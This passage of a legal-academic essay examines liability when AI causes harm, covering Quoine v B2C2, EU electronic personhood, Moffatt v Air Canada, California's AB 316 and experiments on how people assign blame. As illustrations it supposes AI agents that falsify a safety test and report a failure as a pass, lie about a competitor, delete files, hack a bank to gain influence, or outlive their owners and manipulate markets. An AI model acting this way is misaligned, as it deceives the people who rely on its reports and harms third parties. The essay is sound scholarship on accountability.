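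In the last case, refusing to attribute knowledge to the machine protects its owner. This liability shield is unusual because B2C2 would escape by saying that its model knew nothing, whereas other companies might say that the model chose to act. If a human trader at B2C2 had spotted the failure and raised his prices, the firm would have lost its windfall, since a company ordinarily answers for what its traders know on the job. A model in his place would let the firm exploit the failure without having that knowledge. Low and Mik's worry about immunity therefore applies more strongly to learned models than to Boonen's program.

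Part of the majority's rule would still apply after the change. A court could ask what the people running the model had learned by the time of the trade. If they had seen the model overcharge on broken exchanges in tests, or had noticed a run of impossible profits, they would know the type of mistake involved, even if they could not say which exchange would fail next. The evidence would then come from test results and monitoring records, whereas in Boonen's case it came from his code and his account of why he wrote it.

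Two proposals from 2026 fit this approach, though neither concerns the Singapore case. Hilbert's comparison with a die-maker raises the same questions about what the developer knew, and Mukherjee and Chang's tests would add the model's own predictions to the evidence. If records showed that the trading model had classed Quoine's exchange as failing before raising the price, that would be a reason to ask why nobody at B2C2 had checked those records.

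Looking to the programmer's state of mind is also harder when a model keeps learning after release. Two commentators on the trial, Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, suggested that a programmer's state of mind can carry forward to a later trade as long as the code has not changed in a way that is inconsistent with it. Boonen's deep price had stayed the same since June 2016, so his reasons for it still applied in April 2017. A model that adjusts itself every day might drift away from its maker's intentions within a week, and a court could then learn little about a trade from what the maker had in mind at the start.

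The rule could also reward ignorance, because a firm that never tests its model has less actual knowledge to disclose in court. Singapore's courts can find that the firm should have known, but then the other side must also prove unconscionable conduct, and the court in the printer case held that nobody acts unconscionably without knowing the facts that make the conduct unconscionable. The majority in Quoine's case noticed the tension between these requirements but did not resolve it. Until a court does, a firm that was merely careless about what its model had learned has a good chance of keeping the money. A legislature could avoid the problem by presuming a state of mind, as a bill in Rhode Island would do.

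## Electronic persons, Air Canada's chatbot and California's ban on blaming the AI

Two months before the trades in the Singapore case, the European Parliament asked whether the law might one day require some machines to pay compensation themselves, though nobody in that case suggested this for the trading program. If a machine can owe compensation, a company that built or used it may be able to avoid liability by blaming the machine. Air Canada later tried to avoid liability for its chatbot without any such law, and California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm by itself.

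### The last option on a list

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, asked the European Commission to propose legislation. Paragraph 59 listed six options for the Commission to consider, and five of them were about insurance and funds. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as drivers insure cars. A compensation fund might supplement the insurance, either one for all robots or one for each category, and people who paid into a fund might get limited liability in return. A public register might let anyone look up a robot's number and find out who had contributed to its fund. The sixth option was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status "in the long run", as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

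Like Matthias, the Parliament thought that existing rules would work less well for robots that learned from their own experience in ways nobody could predict. But other parts of the resolution oppose letting robots excuse their makers. The Parliament wrote that for the time being a human had to be responsible, and that the greater a robot's ability to learn, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. On that principle, a maker who sold a more autonomous machine would bear more responsibility.

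The Parliament also did not claim that robots have minds. It defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control, and called this autonomy purely technological. The status would have been a legal device that assigned debts to the robot, a little like the way as-if attribution assigns it intentions.

Mady Delvaux, the MEP responsible for the report behind the resolution, denied that it called for creating electronic persons. According to Agence Europe, she said it only asked the Commission to study the consequences. She preferred to put responsibility on whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

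The option of limited liability attracted less attention, although it could have protected companies without making any robot a legal person. A manufacturer that paid into the fund would have owed victims no more than a fixed amount. But the Parliament also said that, for harm other than property damage, the law should not reduce compensation merely because a machine had caused the harm, so the cap seems to have been meant for property damage.

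### The open letter

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April, and 257 people by June, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). Euronews (2018) quoted them as calling the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

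Part of the letter disputed, on technical grounds, the Parliament's assumption that nobody could prove liability when a learning machine did harm. As Gizmodo reported, the signatories replied that this overrated even the most advanced robots and misunderstood what it means for a machine to be unpredictable. Their view of what machines can do is less convincing in 2026, when AI agents do things their developers did not expect. Their point about liability still holds, because unpredictable behaviour does not prevent a victim from suing the manufacturer.

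The letter also argued that no existing legal model fitted robots. If robots were persons in the way humans are, they would hold human rights, including a right to dignity. If they were persons in the way companies are, humans would have to represent and direct them. A trust, in which someone manages property for another's benefit, also needs a human manager. The first objection is the weakest, because a legislature can give a machine duties without giving it a right to dignity, just as it lets companies own land but not marry. The second is much stronger, because a victim gains little from suing a defendant that nobody represents or funds.

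The signatories also warned that the status would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018).

### Who stands behind an electronic person?

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had developed this last worry in 2017. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person. A legal person is anything to which the law gives rights and duties, whether or not it can think. Examples include companies, international organisations and a river in New Zealand. Bryson and her colleagues considered what the change would do for the people the law is supposed to serve, and concluded that it would mostly help those who wanted to avoid paying.

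If the agent that falsified a safety test on a drug pump were an electronic person, its developer could tell the injured patient to sue the agent. She might win easily but collect no damages because the agent owned nothing.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant showed that something like this had already happened to an organisation. A group of states set up the International Tin Council, which ran up large debts in the tin trade and could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not usefully sue the Council, and when they sued the member states, the British courts held that the contracts were with the Council alone. The creditors lost because the Council was a legal person, which everyone accepted.

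Ordinary companies also shield people. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, even if the company ruins someone. Courts can disregard the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil. They do this so rarely and erratically that the American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared it to lightning. Legislatures accept this because limited liability lets strangers pool their money in a business. A company has people who can hire a lawyer, appear in court and change how it works. An employee who injures someone on the job may also be personally liable.

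A robot might have nobody like that after its release. Bryson and her colleagues pointed out that the law could require its makers to fund an account for it, but that account could be emptied. Courts can hold people who cannot pay responsible in other ways, including prison, but none of these would mean much to a robot. Bryson and her colleagues accepted that very careful planning might solve these problems, but doubted that the benefits would justify the effort.

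Their argument depends on whether the patient can still sue the other defendants. If she could sue the agent, and could also sue the developer and the pump maker on the same terms as before, she would have lost nothing. Electronic personhood becomes a liability shield only if the new defendant replaces the old ones, and the Parliament's resolution left open whether it would. Anyone who makes the exclusion assumption, as Sparrow did for weapons, will take replacement for granted. Manufacturers would also have an obvious reason to lobby for replacement, since an additional defendant does little for them.

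### A person with a bank account

The strongest argument for electronic persons is that victims would know whom to sue. Someone hit by a driverless car may face a carmaker, a software supplier, a mapping company and an owner who all blame one another. If the car were a legal person with compulsory insurance, the victim could claim from the car, and the companies could argue among themselves later. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* likewise presents personhood as a way to create someone who can be sanctioned. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports that some scholars think limited legal standing for AI could make liability easier to assign and deter negligent design, while others fear it would be a fiction that protects the humans involved.

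The Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies considered the idea in a report of November 2019, which also used the example of a driverless car. Victims would be paid only if somebody insured the car or gave it money, and the group asked who would do so. If the money was not enough, victims would seek compensation from the person who benefited from the car. If it was enough, the car's legal personality would be a formality, because victims would receive what insurance already paid them.

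Suppose the car has a fund of €2 million and causes injuries that cost €5 million. If the victims can sue only the car, they lose €3 million. If they can also sue the manufacturer, they may recover everything, but only if the manufacturer is liable, and the car's legal status does not help them get that €3 million. A fund of €10 million would pay everyone, but so would a €10 million insurance policy in the owner's name.

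A single place for victims to bring claims is still worth having, but it doesn't require a new kind of legal person. A number plate already leads the victim of a road accident to an insurer, and the Parliament's proposed register of robots and their funds would have helped victims in the same way.

The Expert Group concluded that the law did not need to give autonomous systems legal personality to deal with liability. It found that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks that existing people or companies can be held responsible for, and that where they cannot, new laws should be directed at individuals. It did not comment on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

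Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised this as a "radical exclusion of electronic personhood". They also objected more broadly that the group had treated very different products as one category. For each class of product, they would ask how severe the damage could be, whether insurers would cover it, and whether victims could find a single party to sue. On that approach, a legal status might suit a machine with many makers and a working insurance market, even if it made no sense for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are right that the group's reasons are stronger for cars, which usually have an identifiable owner, than for machines in general.

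The Expert Group suggested filling gaps by extending vicarious liability, so that people who use autonomous technology in place of human helpers are liable for it as they would be for those helpers. It imagined a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient. The staff take every precaution, but the robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, for a reason unrelated to its condition when delivered. If a human surgeon employed by the hospital had made a comparable mistake through his own fault, the hospital would have had to pay. The group thought it inconsistent for the patient to get nothing merely because the hospital had used a robot.

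This comparison treats the robot as if it were an employee so that the employer can be held liable. Electronic personhood starts from a similar fiction but can release the employer from liability. So whether a law treats a machine like a person matters less than whom it holds liable. If the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right about vicarious liability, England would need legislation to adopt the Expert Group's extension.

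The Parliament soon abandoned its idea. In October 2020 it adopted new recommendations on liability, which started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's new rules on defective products put liability on manufacturers and other businesses rather than on the software itself.

### Agents that outlive their owners

The Expert Group assumed that there would be a person to hold responsible for what a machine does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an agent for which this may be false. The agent earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It then causes harm, perhaps by manipulating a market. Volunteers around the world wrote its code, so no developer is easy to identify either.

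The paper models its answer on maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts allow claims against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the victims. The paper suggests that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. This doesn't require anyone to believe that a ship or an agent is conscious. The paper treats personhood as a set of rights and duties that legislators can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without gaining the right to vote.

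This answers the worry about a shield better than the Parliament's version did, because it applies where there is no human to shield. But it would be harder to enforce against an agent than against a ship, which is valuable and has to enter a port sooner or later. An agent can move its money in seconds and run as several copies, so a victim would be unlikely to find it with enough money left. The rule would also encourage owners to become untraceable if that let them escape liability. The law would need to keep the original owner liable for releasing such an agent, and use the agent's money only as an additional source of compensation.

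The remedy also probably does not require legal personhood. American courts hear forfeiture cases against cash and cars without treating them as persons. They could treat an AI agent's account as property and seize it.

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects. These lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes as about software. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, discusses AI alongside embryos in the same two states. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing an embryo, so the state does not decide whom to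 protect based on their abilities.

Bans of this kind prevent a developer from shifting liability to an electronic person in those states, though nobody had yet done so. But they do not make any human liable. The developer of the pump agent can still argue that its staff took proper care and could not have expected a false report, a defence that has never required the agent to be a person. The bans may also make it harder for courts in those states to apply the ship model to an agent with no owner.

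### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel.

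Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38 in Canadian dollars. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they had discussed applying for it afterwards. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt turned down the company's offer of a $200 coupon.

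British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers recorded the airline's argument that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Air Canada did not explain why. Rivers took it to mean in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

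The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary of what Air Canada's argument amounted to, but people often attribute it to the airline. A California Senate committee did so in 2025, relying on a BBC article. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that companies will call their software a person.

The argument Air Canada did make, as Rivers recorded it, covered human representatives as well as the chatbot. It would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because of vicarious liability. If a call-centre employee had told Moffatt about the 90 days, the airline could not have escaped liability by calling that employee its "representative".

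Rivers then decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false or misleading information without reasonable care. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given wrong information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one page more than another or check the airline's answers against each other.

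Neither side said much about the chatbot itself. Air Canada did not explain what kind it was, so nobody knows whether a person or a language model wrote the false sentence. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not describe any test it should have run. The contradiction between the chatbot and the web page seems to have been enough for this finding.

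Rivers's statement that a company is responsible for everything on its website sounds stricter than the legal test, which requires reasonable care. If an airline checks its chatbot against its fare rules every day and the chatbot still invents a discount once in a million conversations, his statement suggests that the passenger should win, but she might lose under the legal test. He didn't have to choose between the two, because Air Canada offered no evidence that it had been careful.

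Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares with taxes and charges. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The airline had also relied on the terms of its contract, but Rivers rejected that defence as unproven because it described the terms without supplying the text. Contract terms may be the more promising defence for other companies, because a clause warning customers not to rely on the chatbot avoids the question of what the chatbot is, although courts may refuse to enforce it against consumers.

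The small-claims decision about one plane ticket does not bind other courts, but it became well known because the airline's argument sounded absurd. The decision came up in the California legislature the following year.

### California removes a defence

California's AB 316, a bill by Assembly member Maggy Krell, took effect on 1 January 2026. In civil actions over harm allegedly caused by an AI, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Its definition of artificial intelligence is broad enough to include search engines and the programs that choose what people see on social media.

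Legislators were not responding to a series of companies that had escaped liability by blaming AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), a bill analysis, called the defence "theoretical". It found no sign that anyone had used the defence in California and said it would probably fail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried the defence, but gave no example of one that had succeeded. In the AI lawsuits listed in the Assembly analysis, plaintiffs alleged that humans had designed a tool to discriminate, used an algorithm to fix prices, or carelessly let children talk to a harmful chatbot.

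Supporters of AB 316 wanted the law settled before defendants began blaming AI in court. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability as a corner shop. But courts would probably have rejected the defence anyway, so the law may rarely change the outcome of a case.

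AB 316 may matter when courts divide up damages. Under Californian law, a defendant partly at fault for an injury pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Without AB 316, a developer might ask the jury to put 60% of the fault on the agent. If the jury agreed, the victim could never collect that share of the compensation. A court would probably have refused the request because the agent is not a person, but the new law gives it a direct reason to refuse.

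Business groups opposed the bill. TechNet, which represents technology companies, said it would create strict liability and invite frivolous lawsuits. Assembly staff answered that the bill did not change what plaintiffs had to prove. In a joint letter, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim of the bill but feared that courts might use the law to exclude any evidence of how an AI had behaved, even when that evidence was relevant to causation, the foreseeability of the harm, or the fault of others.

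The law as passed expressly keeps these arguments available. In the case of the pump, this is how it would apply to the developer of the agent:

| What the developer tells the court | Allowed? | The issue |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent falsified the test by itself, so we are not responsible" | No | The defence that AB 316 removes |
| "A nurse typed in the wrong dose, and the failed test had nothing to do with the overdose" | Yes | Causation |
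| "Our tests gave no sign that the agent would report a failure as a pass, and no careful developer would have expected it" | Yes | Foreseeability |
| "We told the pump maker to repeat every test by hand, and it did not" | Yes | The fault of others |

The first and third statements rely on much the same facts, since in both the developer says that the agent did something nobody had told it to do. But in the third, the developer also has to defend its own conduct, so the patient's lawyers can ask what the developer tested and what it ignored. AB 316 moves the dispute to those questions. Some legislators expected more from the bill during its passage. The Assembly's staff quoted an earlier analysis which assumed that it would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the final text still allows that argument.

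The law is therefore modest. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which backed it, wrote that the law did nothing to make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

### A lie without a liar

Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that the bill barred a defence without first settling when plaintiffs could sue. The group was right that AB 316 leaves that question open, but this is a poor reason to keep the defence, since there is no benefit in letting a company blame its software while legislators work out the rest.

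Suppose a delivery company in Fresno uses an AI agent to answer emails from shops and win new contracts. The agent writes to a florist, falsely, that a competing firm is about to close, and the competitor loses a $40,000 contract. The delivery company had forbidden the agent to discuss competitors, had tested it on several thousand emails without seeing such a claim, and had an employee read a sample of its messages every day.

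The competitor could sue over the false statement or for negligence, but it could well lose either way. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent made up the story on its own, so the email counts as the company's. But for a false statement that damages a business, Californian law generally requires that whoever made it knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and nobody at the company knew that the email existed. The agent's records may show that it had no information about the competitor closing, which would be good evidence of a lie if a person had written the email, but AB 316 does not require the court to treat what is in those records as the company's knowledge. To win in negligence, the competitor would have to show that a careful company would have done more, and it might also face the courts' general reluctance to compensate purely financial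 losses caused by carelessness.

The result would be different if the employee who read the samples had seen the agent tell a similar lie the week before and done nothing. The competitor would then have evidence that the company was reckless, and the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. The result would also be different if a human salesman had written the email to win the contract, because he would have known it was false and his employer would ordinarily have had to pay damages.

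So the competitor bears a loss of $40,000 that it could probably have recovered if a person had told the same lie. The Assembly's staff had asked how lawsuits that require intent, such as those for fraud or defamation, would work when the source of the harm was an AI, and left the question to later legislation. The Expert Group's comparison with a human employee suggests that the delivery company should pay as if its salesman had written the email. Under Rhode Island's bill, the court would presume the missing state of mind. Either approach would require the court to treat the agent's conduct as a lie, and in California a careful company can still deny that anyone lied.

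## Experiments on whom people blame when an AI causes harm

When California barred companies from arguing that an AI caused harm by itself, its legislators knew of no company in the state that had tried the argument, so they could not tell whether a jury would accept it. Psychologists have tested a similar question by asking ordinary people whom they blame when an AI causes harm.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots like people, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". This would work only if people blamed the AI and, as a result, blamed the company less. Someone could be furious with an agent that falsified a pump's safety test and just as furious with the company that sold it, so showing that people blame the AI doesn't prove that they blame the company less, though writers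 often treat it as proof. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, listed as an open question whether blame is zero-sum, so that blaming the AI more means blaming the developer less.

Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which researchers write a short story, change some details for different groups of readers, and compare the groups' ratings.

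### The assistant that robbed a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five such studies with British and American volunteers recruited online. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI assistant to "generate money quickly". The assistant decides on its own to hack hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions. Participants rated the AI and Henry separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it.

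Fifty people read this story. On average, they gave the AI 78 points of blame and Henry 45, and they also rated the AI higher for causing and foreseeing the loss. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the answers referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a moral or legal rule. So people do blame an AI that seems to have acted intentionally.

The next study, with about 160 new participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version Henry orders it to hack the bank, and in another he only asks for money, as before. In the third he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence over society, and hacks the bank for that purpose. Two later studies added a developer to the story or described the AI as two separate components. About 50 to 80 people read each version.

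| Version of the story | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack | 87 | 47 | |
| Henry asks only for money | 50 | 74 | |
| The AI forms its own goal | 49 | 73 | |
| Henry orders the hack, and the developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Henry asks only for money, and the developer had skimped on testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |
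| Henry orders the hack, and the AI has two parts | 93 | 48 and 50 | |
| Henry asks only for money, and the AI has two parts | 28 | 70 and 79 | |

In the first two rows, Henry's blame falls by 37 points when the AI itself chooses the crime, which seems to confirm the fear that AI can shield people from blame. But Henry orders a bank robbery in one version and makes a vague request in the other, and most people would judge the vague request more leniently whoever carried it out.

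The second and third rows are more informative. The AI goes from choosing a criminal method to choosing the goal as well, yet its blame does not rise and Henry's does not fall. If people excused humans in proportion to how much the machine decided, Henry should have received less blame when he had only talked about his campaign. His 49 points may partly reflect uncertainty, because individual ratings varied widely and someone who can't decide might naturally pick the middle of the scale.

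### When a developer appears in the story

The versions with a developer matter most, because a liability shield would mainly protect companies. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer released the AI to stay ahead of competitors, even though its own tests had shown that the AI could find banks' systems and suggest ways to attack them. In the version where Henry asks only for money, the developer had not tested the AI's security adequately, and experts said that adequate tests could have revealed the failure in advance. Henry also leaves the AI unsupervised while he shops for groceries.

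Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions. In the second, they accepted that the AI had decided to rob the bank but still blamed the developer more than the AI, by 82 points to 68. This counts against the exclusion assumption as a description of how people think, although Carro and Lagnado did not set out to test it.

When Henry had asked only for money, adding the developer to the story lowered his blame from 50 to 36, even though in this version he had also neglected to supervise the AI. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, a difference small enough to be chance. When Henry had ordered the hack, adding the developer made no real difference to how much blame he or the AI received. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

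The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The drop in Henry's blame was barely statistically significant. The gap between his blame and the AI's did not change significantly when the developer was present, so Henry's blame may not have fallen more than the AI's did. The researchers also compared two studies with separately recruited participants, whose average ages were 38 and 46, instead of randomly assigning people to stories with and without a developer.

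It is clearer that participants were not dividing a fixed amount of blame. Henry and the AI together received about 124 points without the developer, and all three received about 187 when the developer was included. A sum of separate ratings isn't an exact measure, but if blame were fixed, Henry and the AI would together have lost the 82 points that the developer received, rather than about 19.

Describing the machine as two parts, a language model that plans the hack and a separate tool that carries it out, had a stronger effect on Henry. When he had asked only for money, participants gave him 28 points of blame, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, though he had done the same thing in both versions. This time his rating changed by significantly more than the AI's, although the researchers again compared separate studies. Companies increasingly build products from several cooperating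 agents, and if people judged developers as they judged Henry, a description that listed every component would help the developer. Carro and Lagnado did not test this, since the story with two components had no developer in it.

They argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people kept holding humans responsible when an autonomous AI caused the harm. This conclusion is too strong, because the developer in the story had ignored its tests or skimped on them, and nearly every philosopher who believes in responsibility gaps would blame it too. Matthias's elevator company, by contrast, had not been careless. To find out whether people see a gap, researchers would have to show them a developer who took every reasonable precaution. Even then, the researchers would learn only whom people blame, not whether the blame is fair.

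### The same act by a person and by a machine

Carro and Lagnado also ran the experiment with the roles swapped, using 160 participants. When the AI asked Henry to generate money quickly and he decided to hack the bank, he received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same decision. The AI received 26 points for making the vague request, about half of what Henry received when he made it.

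Following orders reduced blame only for the AI. An AI that hacked the bank on Henry's instructions received 47 points of blame, but Henry received 87 when he hacked it on the AI's instructions. The researchers suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as more or less compelled to obey. That would also explain why the AI receives much more blame when nobody has told it to commit a crime.

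An earlier experiment found a similar difference. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed answers from 513 Americans about a farm whose new fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, "Jarvis", who manages the fields, is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. The versions also vary in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution. In a dry season many people fall seriously ill, and in a rainy one nobody does. Participants rated wrongness, blame and Jarvis's state of mind from 1 to 7.

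Participants attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely, so they also offered more cautious wording, such as saying that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favour this wording for the robot any more than for the others. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution strongly affected how much participants blamed him, with an effect size almost six times that of what kind of agent he was.

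But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. When the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it slightly less if people fell ill than if rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once there are victims, people look for the human who is really responsible. If so, serious harm would make it harder for a company to shift blame onto its machine. The researchers could not check this because they did not ask participants how much they blamed the farming company that used the robot.

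Other experiments have mixed results on whether people blame machines or humans more. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several, and a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues in which the two received similar blame in mental health care. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* also describes earlier research in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task, and gave an autonomous robot more blame and more credit.

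A company that wanted its AI to take the blame might try to make it seem more like a person. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested part of this idea in three studies. The first looked for a correlation between perceived mind and blame in scenarios inspired by real events, and the other two varied how much of a mind the AI appeared to have. People who perceived more mind in the AI were more likely to blame it. Joo also explored whether they blamed the company less, and warned that AI could become a scapegoat. Carro and Lagnado cite the research as showing that the humans received less blame.

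Later evidence suggests that the effect on blame for the AI may be small. In a November 2026 experiment with American mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*) found at most a weak link between seeing a mind in AI and assigning it fault. The correlation was 0.12 for the perceived ability to plan and control oneself and 0.11 for the perceived ability to feel, and neither differed clearly from zero. But the jurors rated the AI systems they used every day, whereas Joo changed how the AI in the story appeared, so jurors who see no mind in their own chatbots might still see one in an agent that conceals evidence.

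### When the shares must add up to 100%

In most of these experiments people could give everyone as much blame as they liked. American juries in negligence cases often have to divide fault into percentages, and a higher percentage for one party then has to come from somebody else. Nguyen and colleagues imitated this with 199 people, who each judged two of four cases:

- Fraudsters clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and stage a fake kidnapping.
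- A man follows an AI-written diet that a friend gave him, and his kidneys suffer.
- An editor gives an unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it.
- An AI agent deletes files from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. This was far more common in the cases about the manuscript and the files, where the deployer had contributed to the harm, than in the other two.

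One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted files and declined to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is a lay version of the exclusion assumption that Sparrow relied on in his argument about the weapon. Another juror gave the AI 35% in the same case but did not think this excused the company, saying that the AI could delete the files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

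The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If a company is responsible for whatever its AI does, the AI's share should go to the deployer. Three jurors happened to give identical answers at first in the manuscript case, with 10% for the author, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI. They then disagreed about what to do with the 15%:

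| Second division | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third increased the author's and editor's shares and cut the deployer's by a quarter. Suppose the author lost $100,000, the law deducts her own share of the fault, and each defendant pays only for its own share. The deployer would owe $55,000 under the first verdict and $30,000 under the third, and the author's total compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

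Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault passes to the victim or the user. By the first juror's strict standard, it happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Much of this was proportional scaling like the second juror's, and when the researchers allowed for that, leakage remained in 26 of 95 answers. The lower figure better measures how often people actively shift blame onto the victim or the user. But the deployer also pays less when jurors merely scale up everyone's share, so a company could gain from having its AI blamed even if the jury never meant to favour the company.

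Leakage is not always unfair, since a juror may reasonably give more of the fault to a careless user if the deployer did nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the deployer should always take the AI's share, though they point out that American law would require this if the AI were an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer above the 60% at which state law can make one defendant pay the whole award.

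The experiment also does not show whether jurors blamed the deployer less because they could also blame the AI. All 199 participants began with that option, so there was no comparison group that never had it. The first juror's answers fit the idea that the AI took fault away from the deployer, but the third juror blamed the deployer less once the AI was removed.

A legislature can exclude the AI in advance from the parties a jury may blame. Colorado did this for some discrimination cases in a 2026 law on automated decisions, which divides fault between developers and deployers. California's ban on blaming the AI takes a similar approach. Neither law stops a jury from blaming a customer for what she typed, or the victim for trusting the answer.

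To limit the damage from leakage, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, so that the victim could collect the full award from either. This would help when fault moves from a rich company to a user who cannot pay, but not when it moves only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers.

### The nearest human

The user in these experiments is often the person closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to such a person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what the machine did. In the drug pump case,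 the operator could be the engineer who signed the release form after the agent reported a pass.

Blaming the operator shields a company without anyone attributing intent to the machine. Shifting blame this way may even work better if people see the machine as a mere tool, because they then look for the person who was using it. So a rule against attributing intent to AI would not protect the engineer.

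The experiments give Elish's idea mixed support. A 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues looked at cars in which a human and an automated system share the driving. When both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less, which looks like a crumple zone. But a 2021 study by Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Carro and Lagnado report that a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues also found that people blamed the system more than the human in driving.

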